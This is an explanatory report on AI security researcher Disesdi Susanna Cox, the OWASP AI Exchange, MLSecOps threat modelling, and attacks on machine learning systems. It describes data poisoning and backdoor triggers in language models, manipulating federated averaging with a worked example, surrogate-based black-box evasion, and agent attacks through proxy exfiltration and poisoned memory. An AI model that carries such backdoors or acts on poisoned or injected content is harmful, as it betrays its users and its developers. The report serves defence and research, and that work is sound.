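# Disesdi Susanna Cox on AI system security and the OWASP AI Exchange

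## Cox's career and her work on the OWASP AI Exchange

Disesdi Susanna Cox is an AI security researcher in Washington, DC. She studies how attackers manipulate machine learning systems and how their builders can defend them. She is also a core author of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open, volunteer-written guide to AI security threats and controls (measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful). The Exchange is a project of OWASP, a software security foundation. Cox has also published, more recently, as Disesdi Shoshana Cox.

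Apart from the guide, Cox is known for a 2022 paper on building security into machine learning pipelines, a 2025 paper on attacks that testing cannot fully cover, and blunt criticism of companies that sell AI security products. Much of that criticism appears in her newsletter, *Angles of Attack*, which has over 2,000 subscribers. In *AI Red Teaming Isn't Enough*, an interview for the podcast of the cloud services company GlobalDots, she said that investors are one of the newsletter's largest groups of readers and that some write to ask her whether a product is real.

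### From red teaming to research

Most of the public account of Cox's career comes from Cox herself. She told GlobalDots that she started as a red teamer, someone who attacks an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points, and that by about 2010 she was looking at how AI systems could break. The slides for her conference talk *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024) list her roles as red teamer, data scientist, machine learning engineer, AI architect and chief data officer. Her speaker biography for the same conference, on OWASP's event site, adds that she started out as a teenage policy analyst and specialises in AI for aerospace and defence.

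OWASP's conference programme lists Cox as an engineer of safety-critical AI at ARCS Aviation. Her GitHub profile lists her as chief data officer at BobiHealth and a member of the AI safety consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. Her code there includes a game-theoretic model of information warfare, a study of machine learning attacks on hardware "fingerprints" meant to authenticate drones, and a method for measuring cultural bias in small collections of text.

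By the time Infosecurity Magazine published her biography, she was a consulting researcher who trained executives, security and data teams, and investors. Her 2026 biography at SANS, a security training institute, lists her as chief executive of a company that has not yet launched publicly. The order of her jobs is fairly clear, but none of these pages dates them individually, so the length of each stage is unclear.

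### How attackers reach a model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly giving it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the answers they want, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Attackers can target the model during training or during inference, when the deployed model processes new inputs.

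Data poisoning means manipulating training data to change how the trained model behaves. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* gives the example of a missile with a camera. An attacker breaks into the training database and adds pictures of houses labeled as fighter planes, so the finished missile attacks houses.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a deployed model handles it wrongly, without tampering with its training. For example, a spammer might respell a few words until the message gets past the filter.

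Model theft means copying the model itself. A thief can break in and take the parameter file, but may be able to copy the model without breaking in. For example, a rival of a company that sells credit scores could submit thousands of invented applicants, record their scores, and train its own model on that data.

A black-box attack is one made without access to the model's internal parameters. An evasion attack may or may not be black-box. Cox said she would start a black-box attack by building a surrogate model, which stands in for the target, and designing attacks against it. For example, a criminal who wants to get payments past a bank's fraud detector, and who knows roughly what fraud data looks like, could train a surrogate, find payments that fool it, and try the same payments on the bank. According to Cox, the attacker needs only an understanding of the domain, not the target's parameters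 or data.

These attacks often come in sequence. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* describes an adversary who steals a model from a development environment, develops an input by experimenting on the copy in private, and only then sends that input to the live system. The victim therefore sees at most one odd query.

### What the Exchange is

Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the Dutch firm Software Improvement Group, founded the AI Exchange in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide". It took its present name a year later. OWASP made it a flagship project in March 2025, together with a sister project on generative AI that publishes a well-known list of the top ten risks for language models. That list is for quick awareness, while the Exchange is meant to be comprehensive, and OWASP applies it to everything from language models to linear regression and hand-written rules. Van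 der Veer is still the Exchange's lead editor. Aruneesh Salhotra runs promotion, collaboration and fundraising, and Behnaz Karimi runs red teaming and training.

The text is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose an edit. It is growing quickly. An April snapshot of OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026) has 321 pages, and the project's home page now lists 383. The authors have waived copyright, so a company or standards body may copy passages without credit. This helps the material spread, including into international and European standards, but makes any one author's influence hard to trace. The project has also become more ambitious. An earlier OWASP page described its mission as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", while the current overview describes the Exchange as, informally, the standard in AI security.

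The authors sort threats by where the attacker gets in:

- **Input threats** come through ordinary use of the model. The attacker supplies inputs and reads outputs, as in evasion or in theft by repeated querying.
- **Development-time threats** strike while a team gathers data and trains or obtains a model. Data poisoning is the standard case.
- **Runtime threats** hit the system in operation by some other route than the model's input, for example by stealing what users type into it.

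Threats are also sorted by whether the attacker wants to disclose something secret, deceive users through a manipulated model, or disrupt the service. This sorting is independent of the one by point of entry. An attacker can leak training data by hacking the database during development, or by feeding a person's record to the finished model and judging from the details of its output whether that person was in the training set. Sorting by point of entry is useful in practice because the two attacks do the same harm but require quite different defences.

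Cox uses this scheme in her teaching. In her 2024 slides, she tells developers to map an AI system's attack surface by learning how data flows through it, where the data came from and who governs it, and then to work through the three groups of threats in the Exchange.

### From a threat to its controls

Each threat in the guide has an entry that leads to the controls against it, and there are more than 50 controls in all. OWASP's description of data poisoning goes beyond the missile example. An attacker can change data in storage, in transit, or at the supplier before the buyer receives it. A supplier may also hand over a model already trained on bad data. An attacker can even poison a recommendation system without breaking in, by opening fake accounts and posting glowing product reviews that the system learns from. Insiders can do most of this more easily than outsiders.

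The controls fall into layers. The outermost applies ordinary security to unfamiliar assets by encrypting the training data, restricting and logging access to it, keeping it in a separate environment, and checking where supplied data and models came from. Some public datasets, such as LAION-400M, a large collection that OWASP names, hold links to images instead of the images themselves. Whoever later controls a linked address can swap the picture, so the recommended check is to store a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short code that changes if the content does.

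The next layer of defence deals with poisoned data that gets through. Engineers can screen the data for quality, add more clean data to outweigh the bad, distort the training data to break up the attacker's pattern, or choose training methods that make a model less likely to memorise odd samples. They can also train an ensemble by splitting the training set at random, training a model on each part, and ignoring any model whose output deviates from the rest. OWASP concedes that this works less well the more samples the attacker has poisoned. With twenty models, five poisoned samples can affect at most five, and the other fifteen outvote them, but five thousand will reach every model.

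The last layer limits the damage if a model goes wrong despite the earlier layers, by giving the model few privileges and making people or fixed rules able to overrule it. This layer is more important than its place at the end suggests, because a good test set may expose the mislabelled houses, but an attacker can poison the data so that the model fails only on rare inputs that no tester thinks to try.

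### Cox's credit, and federated learning

OWASP lists 83 contributors from 25 countries, each with a line on what they did. Cox's entry reads "Federated learning, testing, and much more" and gives her affiliation as OTW. Her SANS biography also describes her as the Exchange's AI Policy Lead, but OWASP's published list of project leaders does not include that post.

No other contributor's credit line mentions federated learning, so Cox is most likely the main source of that control. The same inference does not hold for testing, because at least five other people are credited for it. The credit lines are short, can be corrected by the contributors, and do not show who wrote which sentences. Without the repository's edit history, this report attributes the passages below to the Exchange as a whole.

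Federated learning lets several parties train one model without pooling their data. For example, ten hospitals could train a shared diagnostic model even if they aren't allowed to send patient records to each other. OWASP breaks the process into four steps: a central server sends the current model to the participants, each participant trains its copy on its own data, each sends the updated model back, and the server combines the updates into a new shared model. The cycle then repeats.

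The main advantage of federated learning is that there is no central store of records to steal. Keeping data where it is can also make it easier to comply with laws on moving data across borders, and it saves bandwidth. But OWASP says the method lowers the risk that all the data leaks while raising the risk that some of it does, because the data sits in many places with uneven protection. It also doesn't fully protect participants from the server, since a dishonest operator can manipulate the shared model, compare what it sent with what came back, and reconstruct parts of a participant's training data. The suggested remedy is to share less and add noise, which makes the model somewhat less useful.

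Poisoning gets easier as well. In the commonest method of combining updates, federated averaging, the new value of each parameter is a weighted mean of the participants' values:

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w_k is the value that participant k sends back, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total across all K participants. Suppose the ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data and nine of them return 1 for some parameter. If the tenth is dishonest and wants the shared value to be 5, it can return 41, because (9 × 1 + 41) / 10 = 5. The server never sees the hospital's data. A server that checks incoming updates would catch a value as extreme as 41, so a careful attacker sends less extreme false values over many rounds.

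OWASP notes that no ISO/IEC standard yet covers federated learning as a security control. This matters when assessing Cox's contribution, because the guide had no such standard to restate on this subject.

### The patent

Cox's patent addresses the same weakness. Her 2024 conference biography mentions "patents pending", while her SANS biography says that she holds one. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists it as US patent 12,093,400, "Systems and methods for model security in distributed model training applications", dated 17 September 2024. "Holds" is a little imprecise, because PatSnap's *Patent Drafting Analysis of BOBI, INC.'s Model Security in Distributed AI Training* lists Cox and David Esra as the inventors and BOBI, Inc. of San Antonio as the owner. According to TrademarkDir's *Bobi, Inc*, the company also owns the BobiHealth trademark, which links the patent to the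 employer on Cox's GitHub profile.

In this pregnancy health setting, a server sends a model to a user's device, which collects readings such as pulse, blood pressure or fetal kick counts. The device checks the readings against thresholds and discards anomalies. It then applies differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that nobody can recover an individual's data with confidence, and trains its copy of the model on the result. The trained copy undergoes a security review on the device and another at the server. The server merges it with copies from other users only after both reviews, then audits the central model's performance and sends out an update.

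The double review is sensible. Defense against a deliberate attacker depends mostly on the server's review, because someone who controls a device can switch off any checks that run on it. The device's checks are more useful when bad data reaches an honest user. PatSnap also points out that the main claim requires thresholds without specifying how to generate them, and generating them is much of the practical difficulty. Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new and non-obvious, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops.

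BOBI filed a second application under the same title in August 2024, which may explain the plural in "patents pending". The examiner rejected all 20 of its claims as obvious in light of earlier filings by others, according to IP Author's *Systems and Methods for Model Security in Distributed Model Training Applications*, which covers events up to April 2026. The rejection was not final, and the company could still contest it or amend the claims.

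### What the Exchange recommends on testing

Cox's credit line also lists testing. OWASP's *5. AI security testing* concentrates on AI red teaming, which means testing an AI system by attacking it, and leaves conventional penetration testing to the many existing guides. Ordinary model testing checks whether a model works and how well. OWASP describes red teaming as adding deliberate stress, attacks, and attempts to bypass safeguards.

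Testers start with a list of threats to look for. They design attack scenarios and edge cases, run them by hand or with tools, and document the weaknesses and the risk each one carries. The team then ranks the risks, fixes what it can and estimates the remaining risk. Under the OWASP guide, testers then rerun the tests on the repaired system. The 2025 edition reviews free tools for running the attacks. It covers ART, Armory, Foolbox and TextAttack for models that classify or predict, and PyRIT, Garak and Promptfoo, among others, for generative models.

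OWASP is cautious about how far to trust a good result. An evaluation describes a model's behaviour but does not prove it correct. The result depends on the test data, the model's version, its configuration and the threat model, which sets out what the system is, what can go wrong, what its makers will do about it and whether that was enough. Testers should record all four with the result. A change to the model, a prompt, a connected tool or even a threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, and then the team has to test again.

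Cox would accept most of that, but she rejects the term "red teaming". In security, it used to mean a full engagement that might include walking into the building, and she told GlobalDots that typing prompts into a chatbot does not qualify. She prefers "AI security test". The Exchange kept the industry's term, which is another reason not to attribute its testing pages to her alone.

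## Building security into the machine learning pipeline

Cox wants security work to start long before anyone tests a finished model. Her central claim is that nobody can secure AI at scale without MLSecOps, which integrates security measures specific to machine learning into MLOps, the practices and tools for continuously building, deploying and monitoring models. MLOps grew out of DevOps, in which the people who write software and the people who run it share one automated process for releasing updates.

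An online marketplace might use a model to hide fake product reviews and retrain it every night on shoppers' latest reports of suspicious reviews.

Cox starts from the model's dependence on a continuous flow of data. The company has to collect new reviews, check them, train the model on them and watch for declining performance. Sellers and shoppers change their habits, so a model that worked in March can fail by September without any attack. Cox also reminds companies that their data scientists are probably running experiments, which use and create data that someone has to secure.

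Attackers can exploit those flows. A seller who wants a rival's honest reviews hidden can report them as fake and let the company train on his reports, without breaking into a server. Cox says data was the "new oil" in 2012 and is now the new attack vector.

The last step is to run security controls inside the pipeline each time new data arrives, because a yearly review cannot keep up with a model that changes every night. Cox gave GlobalDots an example in which a team monitors the ratio of red dots to blue dots passing through its system, and a person investigates if the ratio rises by 27%, a number she made up. If the marketplace normally gets 1,000 reports a night and the number of reviews stays steady, the alarm would go off at 1,270 reports.

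Other security specialists have reached similar conclusions. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a 2025 guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, divides the work into nine stages, from planning to monitoring, and lists threats and controls for them. It also lists frequent retraining as a security risk. *Towards Secure MLOps*, a 2025 survey of attacks on these pipelines, reports, citing IBM research, that attackers with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on three commercial platforms, including Microsoft's and Google's.

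The same survey also offers evidence that data is not the only attack route that matters. In the ShadowRay attacks, weak authentication let intruders seize computing resources. At the facial recognition company Clearview AI, a single misconfiguration exposed credentials for its code. Ordinary security would have stopped both. Cox's slides overstate her argument when they call production-grade AI at scale "impossible" without MLSecOps, since companies do run insecure AI at scale. Her claim is also weaker for models that companies train once and rarely update, although these models still take in new inputs.

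### The 2022 paper

Cox set out the approach in *Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare*, published in April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. She proposes an architecture with systems that run security controls as part of daily operations, conduct audits, detect threats in data, and detect information warfare (the manipulation of information to gain an advantage over an opponent).

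In the marketplace, an audit log could show which reports went into each version of the model. A data threat detector could flag a burst of reports from new accounts. Detecting information warfare would mean working out whether one group was behind the burst and what that group wanted.

The paper also describes two ways to model an attacker, the boolean path and the OODA loop, and gives metrics for resilience, which is a system's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Cox makes resilience the goal because, as she tells developers, they cannot prevent every incident.

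GlobalDots introduces Cox as having written the first machine learning security operations paper, and she makes the same claim in the interview. This is hard to confirm, because Zhang and Jaskolka also published in 2022, with much the same idea and a similar name, "SecMLOps". According to *Towards Secure MLOps*, they assigned security duties to everyone from business leads to data engineers, and spread threat modeling, model evaluation and incident response across design, experimentation and production. Cox's paper is dated April, so she has a fair chance of having been first, but "among the first" is the safer description. The paper did get attention in the field. The MLSecOps Podcast, presented by the security company Protect AI, discussed it in the episode *A Closer Look at "Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare"*.

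### The boolean path

In Cox's model, an attacker, whom she calls Red, succeeds only if four boolean (true-or-false) conditions all hold. Red must have access to the system, know enough to attack it, have the resources and skill to carry out the attack, and cause an effect that harms the defender's mission. The defender can stop the attack by making any one of these conditions false.

For the dishonest seller, access means being able to post and report reviews. Knowledge means having some idea of what the filter treats as fake. The resources are a few dozen accounts and the time to run them. The harmful effect is that shoppers stop seeing honest reviews.

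Putting a probability on each condition shows how they combine. The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not Cox's. Suppose the chances are 0.5 for access, 0.4 for knowledge, 0.5 for resources and 0.8 for a harmful effect. If the four are independent, the chance of a successful attack is their product:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08

In machine learning systems they often aren't independent. A seller who can report reviews can also see which ones disappear the next morning, so the feedback loop that gives him access also teaches him how the filter works. If access raises the chance of sufficient knowledge to 0.9, the calculation becomes:

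0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18

The risk has more than doubled, although the seller has no more accounts. It also grows with the number of attackers. If ten sellers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57% in the first case (1 − 0.92¹⁰) and about 86% in the second (1 − 0.82¹⁰).

The same arithmetic helps in choosing a defence. If the company counts reports only from people who bought the product, and this cuts the chance of access to 0.1, the result falls from 0.18 to 0.036. But few companies have good data on any of these chances, and multiplying four guesses gives a result that looks more precise than it is. The model is more useful as a checklist for finding the condition that is easiest to break.

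### The OODA loop

The boolean path leaves out time, which the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) takes into account. The American military strategist John Boyd developed the loop to describe how fighter pilots handle information. The pilot who completes it faster can act before his opponent has caught up.

Cox applies the loop to Red and to the defender, Blue. AI can help Red gather and filter information, decide, and act faster. Access to Blue's data and feedback loops makes Red faster still, because Red no longer has to guess how Blue will respond. In the marketplace, the seller learns every morning whether yesterday's reports worked. If the moderators look for abuse once a week, he gets seven attempts between reviews. MLSecOps would move the checks into the nightly retraining, so both sides would work on the same cycle.

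Three years after Cox's paper, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), published on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, used the same loop to describe attacks on AI agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. The article puts less weight on speed. Its main point is that attackers supply the observations and may have influenced the model's view of the world months before it was deployed. Reacting faster helps a defender little if the attacker supplied the evidence. Cox raises a related concern about access to Blue's data, but her practical advice on where data comes from addresses the problem more directly than the race between two loops does.

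### Three questions and three steps

Cox turns this into a method a development team can use. She bases it on the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement of principles that sets out the four questions a threat model answers. She quotes the manifesto and adds three questions for AI systems.

**Is it secure?** Asking this early gets developers and data scientists thinking about security, especially whether they know everything their system depends on. If the marketplace built its filter on a free language model that someone else trained, and hired a contractor to label the first 50,000 reviews, its threat model should include both the model and the contractor.

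**Can we operationalize?** Cox is asking whether the team can turn its plans into routine work, above all monitoring systems, outputs and data. She says a team without a plan for this very likely has security problems. The marketplace might track the number of hidden reviews per seller, since a sudden jump for one seller could mean a rival is attacking.

A control that works in a pilot can fail when the system grows. Three moderators can check 200 disputed reviews a day, but if the site grows a hundredfold, they will face 20,000 a day and most will go unchecked.

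Applied to the marketplace, her three steps for mapping the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can reach the system, look like this:

1. **Know your data flows.** The team traces a review from the shopper's phone to the database, the training set, the model and the decision to hide it. It also traces the reports, which go back into training and are easy to forget.
2. **Know your data provenance.** Provenance is where data came from. A report from a moderator and a report from an account opened yesterday may look identical in the training set unless the team records the difference.
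3. **Know your data governance.** Somebody has to decide who may change labels, who approves the retrained model and who can restore last week's version.

After mapping the pipeline, the team can work through the Exchange's threats. Cox wants developers, operations staff, data scientists and machine learning engineers to do this together, since each usually sees only part of the pipeline. She told GlobalDots that a company should also use the threat model to decide what to test, rather than paying for randomly chosen test attacks. Threat modeling may also show that the company doesn't need AI for the job, and leaving it out is the cheapest control. Cox also teaches threat modeling, including in a 2026 training with the consultancy Shostack + Associates.

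One of the method's strengths is that it is easy to understand. But Cox's slides include no comparison between teams that used it and teams that did not, so the case for it rests on its logic and her experience.

### Testing the claim on 250 poisoned documents

The best experimental evidence on data as an attack vector came from other researchers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much training data an attacker has to control to poison a model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

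Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to write a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. A large model may train on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so an attacker would have to write 260 million. On that assumption, bigger models are safer because an attacker has to write more.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

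The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. Attacks with 100 documents failed. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

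That supports Cox's view of data as an attack vector, but it also poses a problem for some defences. The Exchange's controls include adding clean data to outweigh the bad, but even a twentyfold increase did not help against this backdoor. The timing seems to matter, because in a separate experiment further training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor. Cox's threshold monitoring would also struggle, since 250 documents among hundreds of millions are too few to trigger an alarm set for a 27% shift. The monitoring might detect the gibberish once somebody uses the trigger, but the attack would already have begun.

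Cox responded within days in *250 Seconds To Breach* (2025). She wrote that specialists already knew poisoning attacks were "virtually unmitigable", and that an attacker could generate the necessary documents in seconds. She also criticised Anthropic for testing, or at least publishing, only the very narrow case of gibberish. An amateur, she said, would need few attempts to work out how to do "something that matters".

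Cox is only partly right that the test was narrow. Souly and colleagues implanted only one behaviour, producing gibberish, in the models they trained from scratch. But they also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They then poisoned the fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour, of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those models learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The paper therefore contains better evidence for Cox's worry than her own post does, although an attacker may find it harder to tamper with a company's fine-tuning data than to post text on the public web.

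The study does not establish Cox's bigger claim that poisoning is "virtually unmitigable". The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive later safety training in a realistic product, and their largest model was small by commercial standards. Anthropic concludes nearly the opposite, calling poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. That advantage depends on how good the inspection is, and the study did not include a detector that finds poisoned documents at scale. Cox says she has run the numbers on more harmful attacks, but she does not give them with the claim.

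The boolean path helps sort out the disagreement. Cox's point about seconds concerns resources, and the study makes that condition much easier to meet. But according to Anthropic, attackers were already limited mainly by access, the difficulty of getting their pages into a training set at all. Access may not be very hard either, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. The harmful effect is the least certain condition, because nobody in the study carried a backdoor from a web page through to a finished commercial model.

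### Extending the method to AI agents

Since 2025, Cox has applied threat modeling to AI agents. Suppose the marketplace replaces its filter with three agents. One reads reviews, another investigates sellers, and the third issues refunds. A bad review can then lead to a payment, whereas before it could only affect what shoppers saw.

In *60,000 Ways To Get AI Agents Wrong* (2025), Cox argues that an agent system's architecture determines its attack surface. This was also the subject of her newsletter's first edition that May. In July, OWASP's generative AI project, a sister project of the Exchange, published a guide to securing agents that made the same point and divided agents into six components. Her series follows the guide's structure and adds her own commentary, covering orchestration and planning in August 2025 and memory in October.

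Orchestration is how a system divides work among agents and passes control between them. If the marketplace's agents work in sequence, a false report from the investigator goes straight to the refund agent. If a supervising agent checks each step, it can stop the error, but an attacker who fools the supervisor reaches all the other agents. Neither design is safer in every respect, and a team has to know which one it has before deciding where to put a control.

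Reasoning and planning add steps between an input and an action, and Cox describes the attack surface here as high-dimensional and growing. A fake review might state that the company now refunds all purchases from a certain seller. An agent that accepts this claim could build a plan that results in theft even though every later step is sensible. A defender who checks only the first input and the last action can miss where the plan went wrong.

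The title of Cox's August post refers to a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios and caused over 60,000 policy violations. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. The results prove, as Cox says, how far agent security lags behind deployment. They are weaker evidence for her point about architecture, because the same attacks often worked across different models and tasks. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from the underlying models and not from how developers connected them.

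The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that architectural choices about memory, access to tools and delegation between agents can contain a vulnerability or amplify it. Cox discusses an example called AgentSmith, a flaw that the company Noma Security found. An attacker could upload an agent with hidden proxy settings to a public library. Anyone who tried the agent would send all their messages through the attacker's server, along with the key to their OpenAI account. Cox points out that the messages could be worth more than the key if, for instance, they held health records. A team that had mapped its data flows would at least have had a reason to check where the messages went. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

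An agent's memory is another place where data can be poisoned. An ordinary chatbot starts each conversation afresh, but an agent may save a note in one session and act on it in another. Cox's October post describes how memory, sharing and sessions combine to create new threats, and later work supports her. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a since-fixed attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. One poisoned item in memory could spread across sessions, users and the smaller agents that Claude Code starts.

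Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also treats memory as a separate layer, one of seven, and criticizes existing schemes for sorting threats by type of attack and ignoring the component at risk. OWASP's guide and Cox's series had already started to fill that gap. Chu adds a useful question about how long a threat takes to appear. A false note saying a seller is trustworthy may do nothing for weeks, until the refund agent reads it. Habler wants companies to govern memory as strictly as passwords and identities. For the marketplace, that would mean recording which review or user each note came from, limiting who can change it, and deleting it when it expires.

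## Why testing cannot cover every attack on a model

A team can use a threat model to decide what to test, but not to determine how much the tests will miss. Cox and Niklas Bunzel, a researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer SIT, address this problem in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025). They argue that nobody can test a model against every attack that might transfer to it from another model, and they propose a smaller test to estimate the risk.

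Suppose the marketplace uses an image model to detect photos of banned goods, such as knives. A seller trains a surrogate and alters a photo of a knife until the surrogate classifies it as a spoon. If the marketplace's model makes the same mistake, the attack has transferred.

### Why attacks transfer

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer. The border between two regions is called a decision boundary, and altering a photo fools the model when the change moves the photo across that boundary. An attack designed for one model transfers to another, meaning it works on both, when their boundaries are in nearly the same place.

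Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close different models' boundaries are. They trained models on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and on DREBIN, a malware dataset. In one test with two neural networks, an attack had to move an image by 1.64 on average to cross a boundary, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. These distances combine the changes to all the pixels. The attacks moved images by 5, enough to cross both boundaries. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, widened the gap to 0.63. That was too little to help, because crossing both boundaries would still take a move of only 2.27 (1.64 + 0.63), well below 5.

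On the malware data, the researchers attacked the models without a surrogate, by changing each program's features in the direction that separates the average malicious program from the average harmless one. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features cut a linear model's accuracy from over 94% to 65%, and a neural network's to 72%.

Attacks do not always transfer from one model to another. The same team added an artificial two-pixel mark to images of 3s and 7s. A simple linear model could not use the mark, while a slightly more complex one relied on it. Small changes to the images fooled each model, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. The team concluded that developers might be able to defend a model against transferred attacks even if it remains vulnerable to direct ones.

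### The 25-dimensional subspace

An adversarial subspace is a connected region of input changes that cause a model to make mistakes. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which an attacker can change the input while staying in that region.

Tramèr and colleagues counted those directions using the gradient, the direction in which a model's error rises fastest. Other directions also work if they lean far enough towards it. If an attack needs at least a fraction α of the gradient's effect, the number of perpendicular directions that achieve this is at most:

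k = 1/α², rounded down

An attack that needs half the gradient's effect has four such directions, and one that needs only a tenth has 100, though the number cannot exceed the number of input dimensions. A model whose error rises steeply can therefore be attacked along many directions.

The researchers ran the count on two pairs of digit-reading networks. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network scans an image for local patterns. These are the averages per image:

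| Type of network | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the target | Random changes within the subspace that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63% |

The 25-dimension figure comes from the first row. Cox and Bunzel cite it to show that adversarial subspaces are large, but they base their own test on convolutional networks, for which the count was about two. Trying every combination of ten step sizes per direction takes 100 tests in two directions and 10²⁵ in 25.

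The last column shows why an attacker doesn't need such a search. Most random changes within the subspace work, so an attacker can easily find one even when listing them all is impossible. Cox described the spaces to GlobalDots as "sparsely clustered", which is misleading because the 2017 study found large connected regions.

According to *PubDef* (2023), if transferred attacks lie in a low-dimensional subspace, training a model on a few of them may be enough to protect it from the rest. The evidence came from only a few images and was clearest for attacks designed on surrogate models that had been trained to resist attack.

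### The argument against full coverage

Cox and Bunzel reason that testers would have to find every overlap between the target's adversarial subspace and those of all the surrogates an attacker might build to cover every transferred attack. The chance of transfer also depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes, how well the two models' gradients line up, and how much the surrogate's error varies. Testers would have to work all this out again for each model. Cox and Bunzel conclude that full coverage may be infeasible, and they doubt that testing can achieve even "adequate" coverage.

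The first conclusion is convincing without formal proof, because a finite set of tests cannot include an unlimited number of surrogates. The second is harder to accept, because whether coverage is adequate depends on the harm at stake. A marketplace that can remove a knife listing an hour later needs less coverage than a hospital does.

The paper's formal evidence is weak. It cites *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020), which studies support vector machines, an older kind of model that separates two groups of data points by the widest possible margin. If an attacker has poisoned 10 of 100 training points, the defender wants to find the 90 points that allow the widest margin, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them. Ding and colleagues proved that even a simple version of this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case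 quickly.

That result concerns cleaning up training data, not evasion attacks on a finished model, which are the subject of Cox and Bunzel's abstract. Their section on coverage, however, opens with black-box poisoning and moves between the two kinds of attack. NP-completeness also describes the hardest cases, and Ding and colleagues went on to explain when a common defence that removes outliers works well.

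### Choosing surrogates by similarity

Because testers can't try every surrogate, Cox and Bunzel want them to choose a few that differ from one another. Ideally, the surrogates' adversarial subspaces would not overlap, and each surrogate would test something new. Cox and Bunzel consider mapping the subspaces "likely infeasible", so they use the similarity between networks as a proxy for overlap.

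They measure it with Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two neural networks represent the same inputs. A tester runs the same photos through both networks and makes a table for each, showing how alike its internal responses to every pair of photos are. If the tables are K and L, the score is:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together. If both networks represent knives and scissors similarly and spoons differently, the score rises.

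The tester then forms two groups of surrogates, one whose similarity to the target is at least r₁ and another whose similarity is at most r₂. The paper suggests about 0.55 for r₁ and 0.35 for r₂. It calls for more than two surrogates in total, with at least one from each group, and says that five or more would give better statistics.

Suppose the marketplace has five surrogates, with scores of 0.58, 0.56, 0.45, 0.34 and 0.30. The first two belong in the high group, the last two belong in the low group, and the one at 0.45 belongs in neither.

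Before release, the marketplace's testers design 200 altered photos on each of the four remaining surrogates and run them on the marketplace's model. If 160, 150, 90 and 80 photos from the four sets succeed, the transfer rates are 80%, 75%, 45% and 40%. The paper doesn't say how to combine the rates. Their average is 60%, but the 80% is also worth reporting because a real attacker may build the surrogate whose attacks transfer most often.

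The thresholds are hard to meet. They come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional image networks. The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 and averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs lie beyond each one. Two of the marketplace's invented surrogates, at 0.58 and 0.30, fall outside the observed range.

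Cox and Bunzel say that users should adjust the thresholds to their own field. They also offer an alternative score that compares only layers at similar depths. Its values range more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75, and Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.7 and 0.45.

### The missing experiment

The paper's abstract describes estimating risk with regression, a statistical method that would predict transfer rates from measurements such as similarity. But the paper gives no regression equation, list of inputs or fitted values. It also reports no experiment, so it doesn't show whether four surrogates chosen by CKA reveal more than four chosen at random.

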